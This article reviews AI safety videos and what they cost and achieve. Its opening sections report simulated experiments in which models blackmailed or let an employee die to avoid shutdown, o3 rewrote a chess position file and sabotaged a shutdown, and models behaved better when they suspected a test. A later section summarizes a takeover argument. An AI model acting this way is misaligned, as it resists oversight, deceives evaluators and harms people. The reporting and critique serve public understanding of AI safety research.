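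In the experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 leading models from several companies into a simulated business. In Spartz's telling, as transcribed in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), each model could read the firm's email. The emails showed that an employee named Kyle planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose him. Spartz says that Claude and Google's Gemini chose blackmail more than 95% of the time, and other models around 80%.

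The second test gives the video its title. An accident traps the employee in a server room where the air is running out, and the model can cancel the emergency alert that would bring help. According to Spartz, Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 let him die in more than half of the runs, and several other models did so in more than 90%.

Spartz tells this story through a series of increasingly troubling questions, asking why the models chose blackmail, whether they knew it was wrong, and what else they would be willing to do. HAL's refusal to open the doors in *2001: A Space Odyssey* appears in the first minute. After describing the two tests, Spartz spends most of the remaining time on how AI learns to cheat. In one example, a program meant to design a fast-moving creature made a very tall one that fell over. In another, OpenAI's o3 model was losing at chess and rewrote the file that stored the position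 of the pieces.

Spartz told Chen and Abramovitch that viewers watched 30% to 35% of his videos on average. The first third of this video ends almost exactly where the server-room test does. A viewer who stopped there would have heard the most frightening results but missed the explanation, including the finding that a plain instruction considerably reduced the blackmail.

### Checking the claims

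The central claim holds up, with the large qualification that the company and its employees were simulated. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the same experiment and reports that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder. Spartz opens by saying that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee". He soon calls the experiment a sting operation, and he refers to scenarios and tests throughout, so an attentive viewer can work out that the employee wasn't real, but someone who sees only the title can't.

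Spartz's claim that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail is harder to defend. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers put the shutdown, the deadline and the affair in the same set of emails. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they gave each model a goal and tools for sending emails and carrying out commands, to see what it would do if reaching the goal or avoiding shutdown required misconduct. Spartz calls the prompts "totally neutral" and invites viewers to read them and run the code, but neutrally worded prompts can still create a situation that leaves a model few ways to succeed without blackmail.

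Spartz also says, and repeats for emphasis, that AIs will resist being shut down even when researchers order them to allow it. This seems to refer to a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control. Palisade told a model working on math problems that asking for another problem would lead to a shutdown, and that it should allow the shutdown. Slashdot's *OpenAI's ChatGPT O3 Caught Sabotaging Shutdowns in Security Researcher's Test* reports that o3 "occasionally" interfered with the process. The result is remarkable because the instruction was so clear, but it falls far short of showing that AIs in general resist shutdown.

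The video's own numbers also contradict such a rule. Spartz says that Claude Opus resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and in 37% after the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage. Later he says the rate was 6.5% when the model believed it was in a test and 55% when it believed the situation was real. These last two figures must come from a different setup than the 96%, since any average of them would lie between 6.5% and 55%, but Spartz doesn't mention this. All four figures show that the model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions and on whether it believes the situation is real. That is also worrying, because a company would have trouble testing whether its model is safe if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

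The experiments provide evidence that current models will sometimes do serious harm in a simulation when they have a goal, a threat to it and the means to remove the threat. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Spartz fairly describes the models as "the very same models that you use today", but very few people give a chatbot control over an emergency alarm.

The claim that any AI able to plan ahead will realize it must survive is an argument, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Most AI risk videos make the same argument about switching a system off. The logic is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish how much weight a particular system will give to survival compared with everything else it has learned. Spartz then forecasts that AI will soon be able to scheme without people noticing. He ends by sending viewers to another of his videos for a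 takeover scenario that he calls "evidence-based". He presents the experiment, the argument, the forecast and the scenario in the same confident voice, and somebody new to the subject would have trouble telling them apart.

### Tone and titles

The titles are more alarming than the scripts. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Spartz released three videos whose titles start with "It Begins". The first is about AI improving itself, the second about attempted murder by an AI, and the third about an AI escaping from the lab. In an earlier title, he calls 2025 the year AI became self-aware. In the attempted murder video, he treats self-awareness as a synonym for situational awareness, which he defines as a model's grasp of who is watching and what is at stake. Most people would take "self-aware" to mean conscious, but a model can recognize a test without being conscious.

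He has also called two of his takeover stories "a realistic scenario" in their titles. Many specialists would dispute "realistic." The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and think such forecasts overestimate current technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. That objection applies to AI risk videos in general, but especially to a channel whose most popular formats are the takeover story and the experiment told as a thriller.

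In Spartz's defense, the blackmail title was accurate, and he says hardly anyone watched the video under it. The server-room test was in Anthropic's paper and he explains it in the video, so people who clicked on "murder" got what the title promised, except that there was no real victim. 80,000 Hours also kept changing its titles and thumbnails until more people clicked. Still, viewers who later learn that nobody was in danger may trust the next warning less, and view counts would not measure that loss of trust.

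### What a million views earns

By September 2025, Spartz had spent $100,000 on his channel's videos, according to Chen and Abramovitch. They added another $100,000 for the estimated value of his year of work, which was not a salary he received. Divided among the 15 videos online at the end of August, the direct cost was about $6,700 per video and the full cost about $13,300. At the full cost, he could make nine or ten videos for the $126,000 that AI in Context's first film cost.

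He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he made roughly $4 per thousand views from ads on his shortest video, which he put at 10 minutes, and $7 on his longest, at 40 minutes. Longer videos earn more because YouTube shows more ads in them. He wrote that a sponsor usually pays five to ten times the ad rate. For a video with a million views, these rates work out as follows.

| Income from a million views | 10-minute video | 40-minute video |
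|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| One sponsorship | $20,000–40,000 | $35,000–70,000 |
| Both | $24,000–44,000 | $42,000–77,000 |

Spartz estimated the price of a sponsorship on a video with a million views at $30,000 to $70,000, with wide error bars. The real range may be wider, because sponsors normally agree on a price before anyone knows how many people will watch.

Ads alone had not paid for the channel by the time of the September accounts. At Spartz's rates, the twelve videos with published view counts would have earned between $30,000 and $40,000 by late August, more than half of it from the *AI 2027* video. That was well under half of what he had spent on production, not counting his time. The later murder video's ten million views, at $4 per thousand, would have earned $40,000, about as much as those twelve videos combined. Its transcript contains no sponsored segment,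 so his most popular video seems to have earned him nothing from sponsorship, the larger source of income.

The source of the original $100,000 is unclear. Other makers of AI safety videos raised money on Manifund, but Spartz appears there as a donor. He gave $2,000 in 2025 to a project to grow an AI safety channel on TikTok.

80,000 Hours pays its video team salaries and takes no advertising. At Spartz's rate for long videos, the 8.9 million views of its first film would have earned about $62,000 in ads, enough to cover the direct cost but less than half of the full cost. Donor funding let the team spend nine weeks on the film without needing it to make money. If the film had drawn 50,000 views, the most the team expected, ads would have earned $350. An independent maker who gets that result a few times in a row has to find another income, so he has a strong incentive to put "murder" in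 a title. The salaried team has a similar but weaker incentive, because its donors also want large audiences.

### Why Spartz makes long videos

Spartz considered making short vertical videos but decided against it. He thinks people who make only short videos have very little influence over their viewers. He wrote that these creators can hardly get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest, while podcasters and makers of long videos can.

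Spartz's main evidence is what advertisers pay. He estimates that a view of a short video earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one, from both ads and sponsorships. Podcasters can charge more per view than makers of long videos. Spartz treats these prices as a fairly objective measure of influence, since sponsors pay for results. He thinks it reasonable that a sponsorship on a long video with one million views would sell more than one on a short video with 100 million. He adds that almost all makers of short videos struggle to move into long ones, while moving from long to short is fairly easy.

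He made this case to forum members who doubted that a video's value grows in proportion to its length. One of them would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour in depth, because a good speaker says the most important things first. Spartz agreed that each extra minute is worth less than the one before, but thought the decline was gradual. He also conceded that short videos are probably still useful for introducing people to the subject.

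Advertising prices are better evidence than most people in this debate have offered, but they measure influence over purchases. Buying a mattress on a podcaster's recommendation is a much smaller decision than changing careers or writing to a legislator. The prices also partly reflect how many ads fit into a video. On Spartz's figures, a 40-minute video earns less than twice as much per view as a 10-minute one, so it earns less per minute of video. This is no reason to think that short clips persuade better, but it makes the ad rate a poor guide to how long a video should be.

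The example of Rob Miles has a similar weakness. He was making long videos about AI safety years before YouTube introduced Shorts, so the people who found the field through him had few short videos that could have introduced them to it. Spartz seems to have been less strict as a donor than as a video maker. When he gave to the TikTok project, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if it reached 10 million views a month within a few months.

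## The first attempt to measure value for money, September 2025

On 12 September 2025, two months after the *AI 2027* film came out, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published a ranking of AI safety video makers by how much attention each had won per dollar. Chen works at Manifund, and Abramovitch awards grants on the platform's behalf as a regrantor. Chen wrote in the introduction that he wanted better estimates of what Manifund's projects achieved and was considering a fellowship for video makers.

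They modeled their work on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning and spreadsheets. People who compare health charities have common units such as the disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. AI safety had no such unit. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* was an earlier attempt, based on about 20 hours of thought, to work out whether Manifund could take on GiveWell's role. Abramovitch started with YouTube because anyone can watch the videos and look up the view counts, while outsiders see little of what lobbyists do and find technical research hard to judge.

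### How the estimate works

Chen and Abramovitch measure output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM), which are viewer-minutes multiplied by three scores:

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random sample of humanity scores 1, and an audience scores higher if its members have more influence, money or talent, or are about to choose a career. Abramovitch expected scores between 0.1 and 100, mostly between 1 and 10, though he thought an audience of only the US president might score a billion.

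Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers both how well a video gets its point across and how important the point is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, the standard for comparison. Someone who values four minutes of another video as much as one minute of Miles gives the other video 0.25. Scores normally range from 0.01 to 10.

Qm measures how well a video's message matches the scorer's values, from −1 to 1. If a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video with the exact opposite of the donor's preferred message scores −1. Two donors can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores.

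He wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and asked the creators for their actual watch time. When they didn't send it, he assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video on average, a figure he took from conversations with creators. He first guessed 50% for Species, but Spartz corrected him and sent the data.

Abramovitch counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the maker could have earned elsewhere. Otherwise a channel whose maker lived on savings would look cheap. He also subtracted ad and sponsor income from costs, which works badly for a channel that nearly supports itself. For Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's interview podcast about AI, he put two years of costs at $750,000 and revenue at $500,000. The net cost of $250,000 makes the podcast look three times as cost-effective as it would without the subtraction. With another $250,000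 in revenue, its net cost would be zero and its cost-effectiveness infinite. Abramovitch admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks my formulas".

### What a dollar bought

According to Chen and Abramovitch, good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. They compared this with the price of buying attention directly. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. A YouTube ad costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second spot in the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, or 24 if American viewers count triple.

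This comparison favors the channels, because the 10 and the 8 are raw minutes while the 150 to 300 include quality scores, and every channel scored at least 2 for its audience. But the prices for buying attention leave out the cost of making something to show.

The raw figures are easier to compare. Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar on the day it came out. He also published scores that combined views with viewer-minutes. The viewer-minutes in this table are back-calculated from those scores, so they are approximate.

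| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 350 | 36 |
| Species | 340 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 240 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 170 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi on YouTube) | 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 18 | 217 |

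After adjusting for quality, Abramovitch ranked Species and Cognitive Revolution highest, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. He concluded that long podcasts and short clips did worse, although Cognitive Revolution is a podcast of long interviews.

Articles may also be a cheap way to get attention. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mostly through newspapers and magazines, replied with an estimate of 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. He thought his readership figures, which were mostly based on circulation, might be too high.

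### The AI 2027 film as an example

By December 2025, viewers had spent 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes, watching the *AI 2027* film. That is 525 viewer-minutes per dollar at the $160,000 cost Messinger gave, or 667 at the $126,000 figure Floyd had given Abramovitch. The September figure was about 350 because the film had roughly half as many views then. People keep watching a film after the spending on it ends, so a ranking at any one date understates the value for money of recent videos.

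The quality scores change the result far more than the cost does. According to Trazzi, Abramovitch gave AI in Context a fidelity score of 0.5. The other scores below are illustrative and fall within the ranges Abramovitch gave.

| Somebody who thinks that | Qa | Qf | Qm | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viewers take in very little | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 53 |
| the film is half as good as a Miles video | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 790 |
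| the film and its audience match Miles's | 12 | 1 | 1 | 6,300 |
| the film's message does harm | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −525 |

The two cost figures differ by about a quarter, while the positive results in the table differ by a factor of more than 100. A donor choosing between two channels can ignore much of the error in the scores, because any error that affects both equally cancels out. Chen similarly wrote that he was more confident in the relative rankings than in the worth of one QAVM. But the errors cancel out only if they affect every channel in the same way, and the makers soon objected that they did not.

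Rational Animations, which makes animated videos about AI and other topics, had the most views of any channel on the list but came eighth, with or without the quality scores, because it had spent so much. Abramovitch first estimated a total of about $3.5 million from public grants, and the channel then told him that it had received $4,395,132. He said this was more than all the others had spent combined. The same money would pay for 27 films at $160,000 each. One commenter wrote that he would probably rather fund 80,000 Hours even if its later films did only a tenth as well as its first. Those films would get about 52 viewer-minutes per dollar, still more than the 30 for Rational Animations. However, the 30 is an average over everything Rational Animations has made, including videos that few people watched, while 80,000 Hours' channel, AI in Context, had released only one film.

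### Trazzi's corrections

Michaël Trazzi had two entries in the ranking, his YouTube channel and his TikTok account, where since June he had been posting short clips from interviews about AI. In *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, he argues that outreach aimed at people who watch long YouTube videos misses a younger generation.

Trazzi replied to Chen and Abramovitch that their viewer-minutes for the clips were too low by a factor of ten. Their 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, at a cost of $24,000, implies about 430,000 minutes, while Trazzi counted 4.15 million. He also objected to the cost, which he put at $8,000 because he had worked for four weeks under a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch answered that he counted everyone's unpaid time, and that thirteen weeks had passed since the first clip, which made the cost $26,000. Trazzi told him to use that figure. The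 result is 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, which moves the clips from last place to fifth.

The mistake came partly from haste. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes but received view counts, which he multiplied by an average length. Trazzi said he had been away from his computer on the day of the request, and that the authors had turned down his offer to help if they delayed publication. Chen said he and Abramovitch together had the equivalent of about a quarter of one full-time job for the project, and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public.

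They also disagreed about quality. The authors had given the clips an overall score of 0.1 and the YouTube channel 0.2. Trazzi pointed out that his second most-watched YouTube video was an interview with Miles, whose own videos scored 60 times higher. Cognitive Revolution, which scored 12 times higher, had reposted one of his interviews. He gave his YouTube channel 2.7, the product of 6 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for alignment. As evidence about his audience, he cited a CPM of $14.80, which would be in the top 2.5% in Britain according to one website. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 0.2 seemed unreasonable. Trazzi is not a neutral judge of his own channel, but his examples are good, since an interview with Miles should not be worth 98% less because Trazzi uploaded it.

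Trazzi was less convincing about TikTok. He first scored the clips 0.9 for fidelity, and Nanda objected that most people on TikTok are scrolling idly and take in little. Trazzi then halved the score after noticing that Abramovitch gave even Cognitive Revolution only 0.5, which lowered the clips' overall score from 2.0 to 1.0. At 1.0, the clips yield 160 QAVM per dollar, within the range for good channels. At the authors' score of 0.1, they yield 16. Trazzi supported his audience score by noting that 61% of his TikTok viewers were over 35, but this weakens his case that the clips reach young people.

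Trazzi found another error in the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Abramovitch had credited the podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's entire YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views went to three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had about one million. At the estimated cost of $500,000, the podcast gets 2 views per dollar rather than 35. Abramovitch agreed that this entry had wide error bars.

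His last objection was that some of the podcasts had bought much of their audience with ads, as their few likes suggested. If nearly all of a channel's views come from ads, its viewer-minutes per dollar mostly reflect the price of advertising. Abramovitch replied that the cost already included advertising, and that ads don't work very well unless people also find the videos on their own. That accounts for the cost, but the audience score would still be too high if people who see an ad care less about the subject, and Chen agreed with Nanda that they probably do.

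### What Robert Miles's videos cost

Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages, so the entry for his channel was mostly guesswork. Abramovitch had assumed funding of $100,000 a year for ten years and used the 33% assumption to estimate 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, a total he got from an AI research tool, and that people had actually watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. The estimate also seemed to leave out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Using a modified version of Abramovitch's program, he estimated those at another 97.3 million minutes. He concluded that Chen and Abramovitch had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, depending on whether his earliest videos, which he made without funding, count.

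| What counts | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's channel, actual watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| His channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |
| The same, counting only grants | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

Miles is clearly right about the watch time on his own channel, but his figure for the cost is harder to accept. Chen said the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while he paid for his own work. Abramovitch had counted Trazzi's unpaid weeks, so to be consistent he had to count Miles's unpaid years too. However, $100,000 a year was a guess, and another commenter pointed out Miles had spent some of his grants on projects other than videos, so the true cost may well be below $1 million.

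The Computerphile videos are difficult to assess because the minutes are only partly Miles's achievement. He explained the ideas, but Computerphile provided the audience, so a donor who paid for a new presenter with a new channel would not get those minutes. None of these figures include Computerphile's production costs.

Multiplying the original 32 viewer-minutes per dollar by Miles's overall score of about 12 gives about 380 QAVM per dollar. This is above the range of 150 to 300 given for good channels, so that range is only a rough guide. Using his actual watch time would give about 560, and including Computerphile would give about 1,700.

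Miles's actual watch time was almost 50% higher than the estimate based on the 33% assumption, while Trazzi reported that people watched an average of only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Using one percentage for every format probably made the podcasts look better than they were and Miles look worse.

### Fifty people in San Francisco

Miles got 12 for audience quality, three times Rational Animations' score. This was based largely on an informal poll in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people, in various wordings, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Four were acquaintances in the field whom Abramovitch messaged, and he met the others around Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that the sample was biased toward San Francisco and AI safety, but thought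 the result so striking that Miles perhaps deserved an even higher score.

The poll is good evidence that Miles has influenced people who now spend time around AI safety, but weaker evidence about the quality of his average viewer, because Abramovitch didn't ask any of the millions who watched Miles and then did something else. Trazzi also noted that Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face, so his name comes to mind easily. The poll may also have come too early to show the influence of the *AI 2027* film, which had been out for two months. Abramovitch wrote that people often take one to three years to make a big career change.

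Abramovitch's second argument doesn't depend on the poll. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise on math channels with modest view counts, because a few of the viewers could become traders. He and Chen considered scoring audiences by income, which would give an average American a score of about 7, but decided that this was too controversial and didn't capture what they wanted, because they cared more about a poor computer science student at MIT than about a mid-level property developer in Miami.

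The poll also helped decide who was on the list. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading figures in AI and whose fans include heads of state. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes are about AI safety and nobody in the poll had named him. Another commenter suggested including Patel and using the quality scores to account for his episodes on other topics, which seems better.

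### Is an hour worth thirty times as much as two minutes?

The formula gives a viewer's sixtieth minute the same value as the first. Jeff Kaufman, the forum member who preferred having 100 million people watch for two minutes to having 4 million watch for an hour, doubted this. This table shows the total value, in millions of units, for four ways that value could grow with the minutes each viewer watches.

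| How value grows with minutes | 100 million × 2 minutes | 4 million × 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 200 | 240 |
| Minutes to the power 0.85 | 180 | 130 |
| Square root of minutes | 141 | 31 |
| Logarithm of (1 + minutes) | 110 | 16 |

If value is proportional to minutes watched, four people watching for an hour produce a fifth more value than 100 people watching a two-minute video. Slightly diminishing returns reverse this. If value grows as minutes to the power p, the two audiences tie when 100 × 2^p = 4 × 60^p, which gives p ≈ 0.95. For any smaller p, the two-minute video produces more value.

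Abramovitch agreed that value grows more slowly than minutes, but thought the difference small enough to ignore. He was unsure about Kaufman's choice, but was "pretty sure" he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. If he were indifferent at those numbers, p would be between 0.83 and 0.88, and an hour would be worth 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes. Under the formula it is worth 30 times as much, so on his view the formula overrates the hour by less than a factor of two. Dickens thought the logarithm was about right, and under it an hour is worth less than four times as much as two minutes.

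Abramovitch valued length because he thought people act on things they have spent time with. He asked when anybody had ever done something because of a video shorter than a minute, and compared this with a ten-minute video, a long podcast and a book. If he is right, the first minute may be worth almost nothing, and value may rise steeply only once a viewer understands the argument. None of the four curves has this shape. Another commenter, Matt Brooks, replied that basically nobody acts on any single video, even a good one of 30 minutes. He thought short clips were useful because the platform then shows the viewer more videos on the subject. He preferred 20 million views of 25 seconds to 500,000 views of half an hour, though the half-hour views total almost twice as many minutes.

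These claims are hard to test with channel statistics. Chen pointed out that view counts don't show how many different people watched, so a million minutes could come from newcomers or from the same few fans. Another commenter said that counting viewer-minutes was like counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when what matters is how many cases of malaria they prevent. Trazzi wanted to count what viewers did, such as writing to their representatives, but said he didn't know how to measure this unless creators tracked the response to their calls to action.

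Dickens's ranking by views per dollar goes to the other extreme, giving someone who watches for a few seconds the same weight as someone who watches for an hour. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, against 36 for AI in Context. Dickens also tried a compromise, the geometric mean of each channel's relative scores for views and viewer-minutes. On that measure AI in Context led with 1.55, Species had 1.52 and the clips were fifth with 0.85. He calculated these scores before Trazzi posted his correction, which raises the clips from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. That roughly triples their score, so they would come first here as well.

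### What is left after the corrections

AI in Context and Species take the first two places by viewer-minutes, and only Trazzi's clips are clearly ahead of them by views. Both channels got more than 40 times as many viewer-minutes per dollar as YouTube ads. A donor would prefer the ads only if they valued a minute of an ad more than 40 times as much as a minute of these videos, and few would, since people who see an ad did not choose to watch it. Rational Animations is still expensive by either measure, though less so for a donor who scores its audience as highly as Miles's.

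Chen had expected many cheap videos to do better than a few expensive ones, and took the success of AI in Context as evidence against this. Dickens thought the result came from counting minutes, but AI in Context also does well in his ranking by views. The larger problem is that the evidence was a single film. Messinger wrote in the same discussion that, by default, people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean" from the next one. The next film did reach fewer people, though still millions.

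The conclusion that short clips are a poor use of money does not hold up, because it depended on a count that was ten times too low and on a fidelity score of 0.1. Kaufman had already said that it "falls pretty directly out of the metric you chose". The clips may still be poor value, but showing this would take evidence that viewers remember little or do little afterward. Miles's ranking is also uncertain, since his viewer-minutes per dollar could be as low as 46 or almost as high as 480.

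The results are of little use to a donor deciding whether to fund a new channel. Chen and Abramovitch measured the average return on past spending and wrote that the return on the next dollar would probably be a better guide. Liron Shapira, whose show Doom Debates ranked near the bottom, objected that the method undervalues projects that spend early and grow later. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every maker would argue for a generous forecast. Jamie Harris, another commenter, raised the opposite problem, that judging video as a whole would also mean counting channels that failed or never found an audience, which would lower the average.

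Abramovitch planned to extend the estimate to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare video with research and lobbying. At the end of September 2025 he added *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, to the figures without quality scores. A reader had calculated about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar for the film, using a $20,000 prize it had won in place of its unknown cost. No second edition seems to have followed. A copy of Chen and Abramovitch's text with comments dated as late as October 2025 still gives Miles's cost as $1 million and his audience as 31.6 million minutes.

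Mox gave a similar number when advertising a fellowship for twenty new video makers. It said, without giving a source, that each dollar put into AI safety video yields about 120 viewer-minutes, and called this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". The number is plausible as an average for established channels, but beginners will probably do worse. Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, whose first group of makers worked in San Francisco from January to March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the fellowship's report, gives the group's reach as more than 7 million estimated views but doesn't include viewer-minutes or cost.

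## AI in Context after the launch, late 2025 to 2026

AI in Context's *AI 2027* film had 6 million views when 80,000 Hours announced the channel's second film, but the team thought there was a good chance that this success had been "lightning in a bottle". They planned the second film as a test. It would again tell a story with high production quality, over 35 to 40 minutes, but the team would write the story themselves instead of adapting one by well-known forecasters. If it did well, they would try to make similar films faster, or several at once.

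### The MechaHitler film

On 8 July 2025, the day before AI in Context released its first film, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had what Floyd and Messinger call "a full-scale Nazi meltdown". For 16 hours the chatbot, which can post directly on X, harassed users, posted Nazi messages and called itself MechaHitler. AI in Context's film about this came out around 3 October, the date of *AI in Context Video #2 Official Launch Watch Party* (2025). Its YouTube title became *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One*.

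The immediate cause was a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before any user writes to it. xAI had used the wrong prompt by accident, but it was surprisingly similar to the intended one. Floyd then covers how xAI works, how it treats safety, and how Musk went from an early advocate of caution to a more mixed position. 80,000 Hours points out that Musk once proposed measuring AI safety by the "meantime to Hitler".

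The team picked the story because many people had heard of it and because it was grim in some places and funny in others. It also let them introduce drier subjects, such as loss of control, concentration of power, competition between AI companies, and jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions). They cut parts of the story and left out many counterarguments, and were not sure that either choice was right.

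Some viewers thought the film was too soft on Musk and suspected that its makers feared a lawsuit, while others thought it was too hard on him, or "woke". Messinger took the split as a sign that the team had handled a difficult subject well, and noted that very few people seemed angry. But complaints from both sides don't show that a film is fair, and one complaint has some substance. Several viewers rejected the statement that nobody had intended to make Grok behave badly. If the accidental instructions closely resembled the intended ones, xAI didn't intend the Nazi posts but had deliberately come close to the conditions that produced them.

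### A smaller audience at a higher price

The film took about 11 weeks, two more than the first, partly because the team had to find a subject. 80,000 Hours spent about $64,000 on it directly, compared with $50,000 for the first. The team filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where crews and studios cost more than in London, and paid for travel, a large industrial studio and many props, some of which Messinger later thought unnecessary. She estimated the full cost at about $174,000. She had not asked her colleagues how long they worked on this film, so she assumed the same 450 hours as for the first.

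By 24 December 2025, the film had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of watch time. Its full cost works out to about 42 cents per hour watched, almost four times that of the first film. Messinger gives 39 cents, which would fit a cost of about $163,000. In the units Chen and Abramovitch used, the film produced 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with 525 for the first film by the same date. Messinger guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At 42 cents per hour of video, the equivalent of one hour of reading would cost between $1.25 and $125.

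According to Messinger, the average view covered 35% of the film, up from 29% for the first, but the available figures are inconsistent. A total of 419,000 hours over 2.7 million views is 9.3 minutes per view, about the same as for the first film. A forum member put the average at about 13.5 minutes, which at 35% implies a film of about 39 minutes. At that average, 2.7 million views would total more than 600,000 hours, at a cost of 29 cents per hour. Perhaps the watch time came from an earlier date than the view count. It is unclear whether people watched the second film for longer than the first.

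Messinger had several guesses about why fewer people watched the second film. Its second half "trails off", without the emotional climax of the first film, and a new channel's second film is less of a novelty. People also shared it less. Sources outside YouTube brought in 4% of the first film's views (roughly 350,000) and 1.1% of the second's (roughly 30,000). That difference accounts for only about 5% of the gap in views, though sharing can matter more if it helps YouTube find the right viewers early on. Most of the gap must still come from how often YouTube recommended each film and how many people then clicked, and Messinger says the second film had the higher click-through rate.

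One forum member suspected that YouTube had suppressed the film, since many creators believe the platform disfavors videos about violence and sex. Messinger's evidence was mixed. The film had enough viewer votes for YouTube's "hype" leaderboard but never appeared on it. But she saw nothing odd in the ratio of comments to views, and 2.7 million views is a lot for a suppressed video.

The film's most prominent fan was Hank Green, a science presenter and author with a large YouTube following. He told his subscribers to watch it twice so that YouTube would "show it to every person on the internet". According to Messinger, he had not promoted anyone else's channel in this way for a year. She saw no clear effect on views and no obvious jump in the subscriber graph, but she thought he had probably brought in subscribers because many commenters said they had come from him. The film gained the channel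 about 50,000 subscribers, slightly fewer per view than the first film.

### The whole argument

The channel's third film came out on 10 March 2026. 80,000 Hours wanted to present, at least once, a complete argument that people could lose control of AI and die as a result. The team based the film on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two had worked on the problem for decades before deciding that research would come too late and they should warn the public instead.

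Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train AI rather than program it, adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained to succeed at long, difficult tasks will come to act as though it wants things, because planning and persistence help it succeed, but that what it wants will only loosely match what the engineers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, and people then invented sweeteners that have none.

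The authors argue that for most goals a superintelligence might end up with, people would be useless to it or in its way, and it could use the resources they live on for something else. They say it would win a conflict, perhaps by means nobody had thought of. Engineers normally learn from failures, they add, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it. They conclude that no one should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that governments should stop companies from trying.

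Each step is easier to accept in a weak form than in the form the conclusion needs. Training does produce behavior that developers didn't intend, as the blackmail experiments in Spartz's film show. It is a much stronger claim that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly leave no room for people, or that developers could learn nothing useful from weaker systems first. The AI in Context team did not agree with everything in the book, and Floyd tells viewers where he and his colleagues differ from the authors. On its website, 80,000 Hours turns the book's title into a question, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

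To keep viewers watching, the team adapted the book's central story, about a fictional AI called Sable, and worked current research into it. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours because he wanted to understand how Soares sees the world rather than have him summarize the book. He also spoke to Congressman Bill Foster, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The interviewees hold a range of views on the book, so viewers hear doubts from people with some standing. In the first film, doubts appeared only in a few clips near the end.

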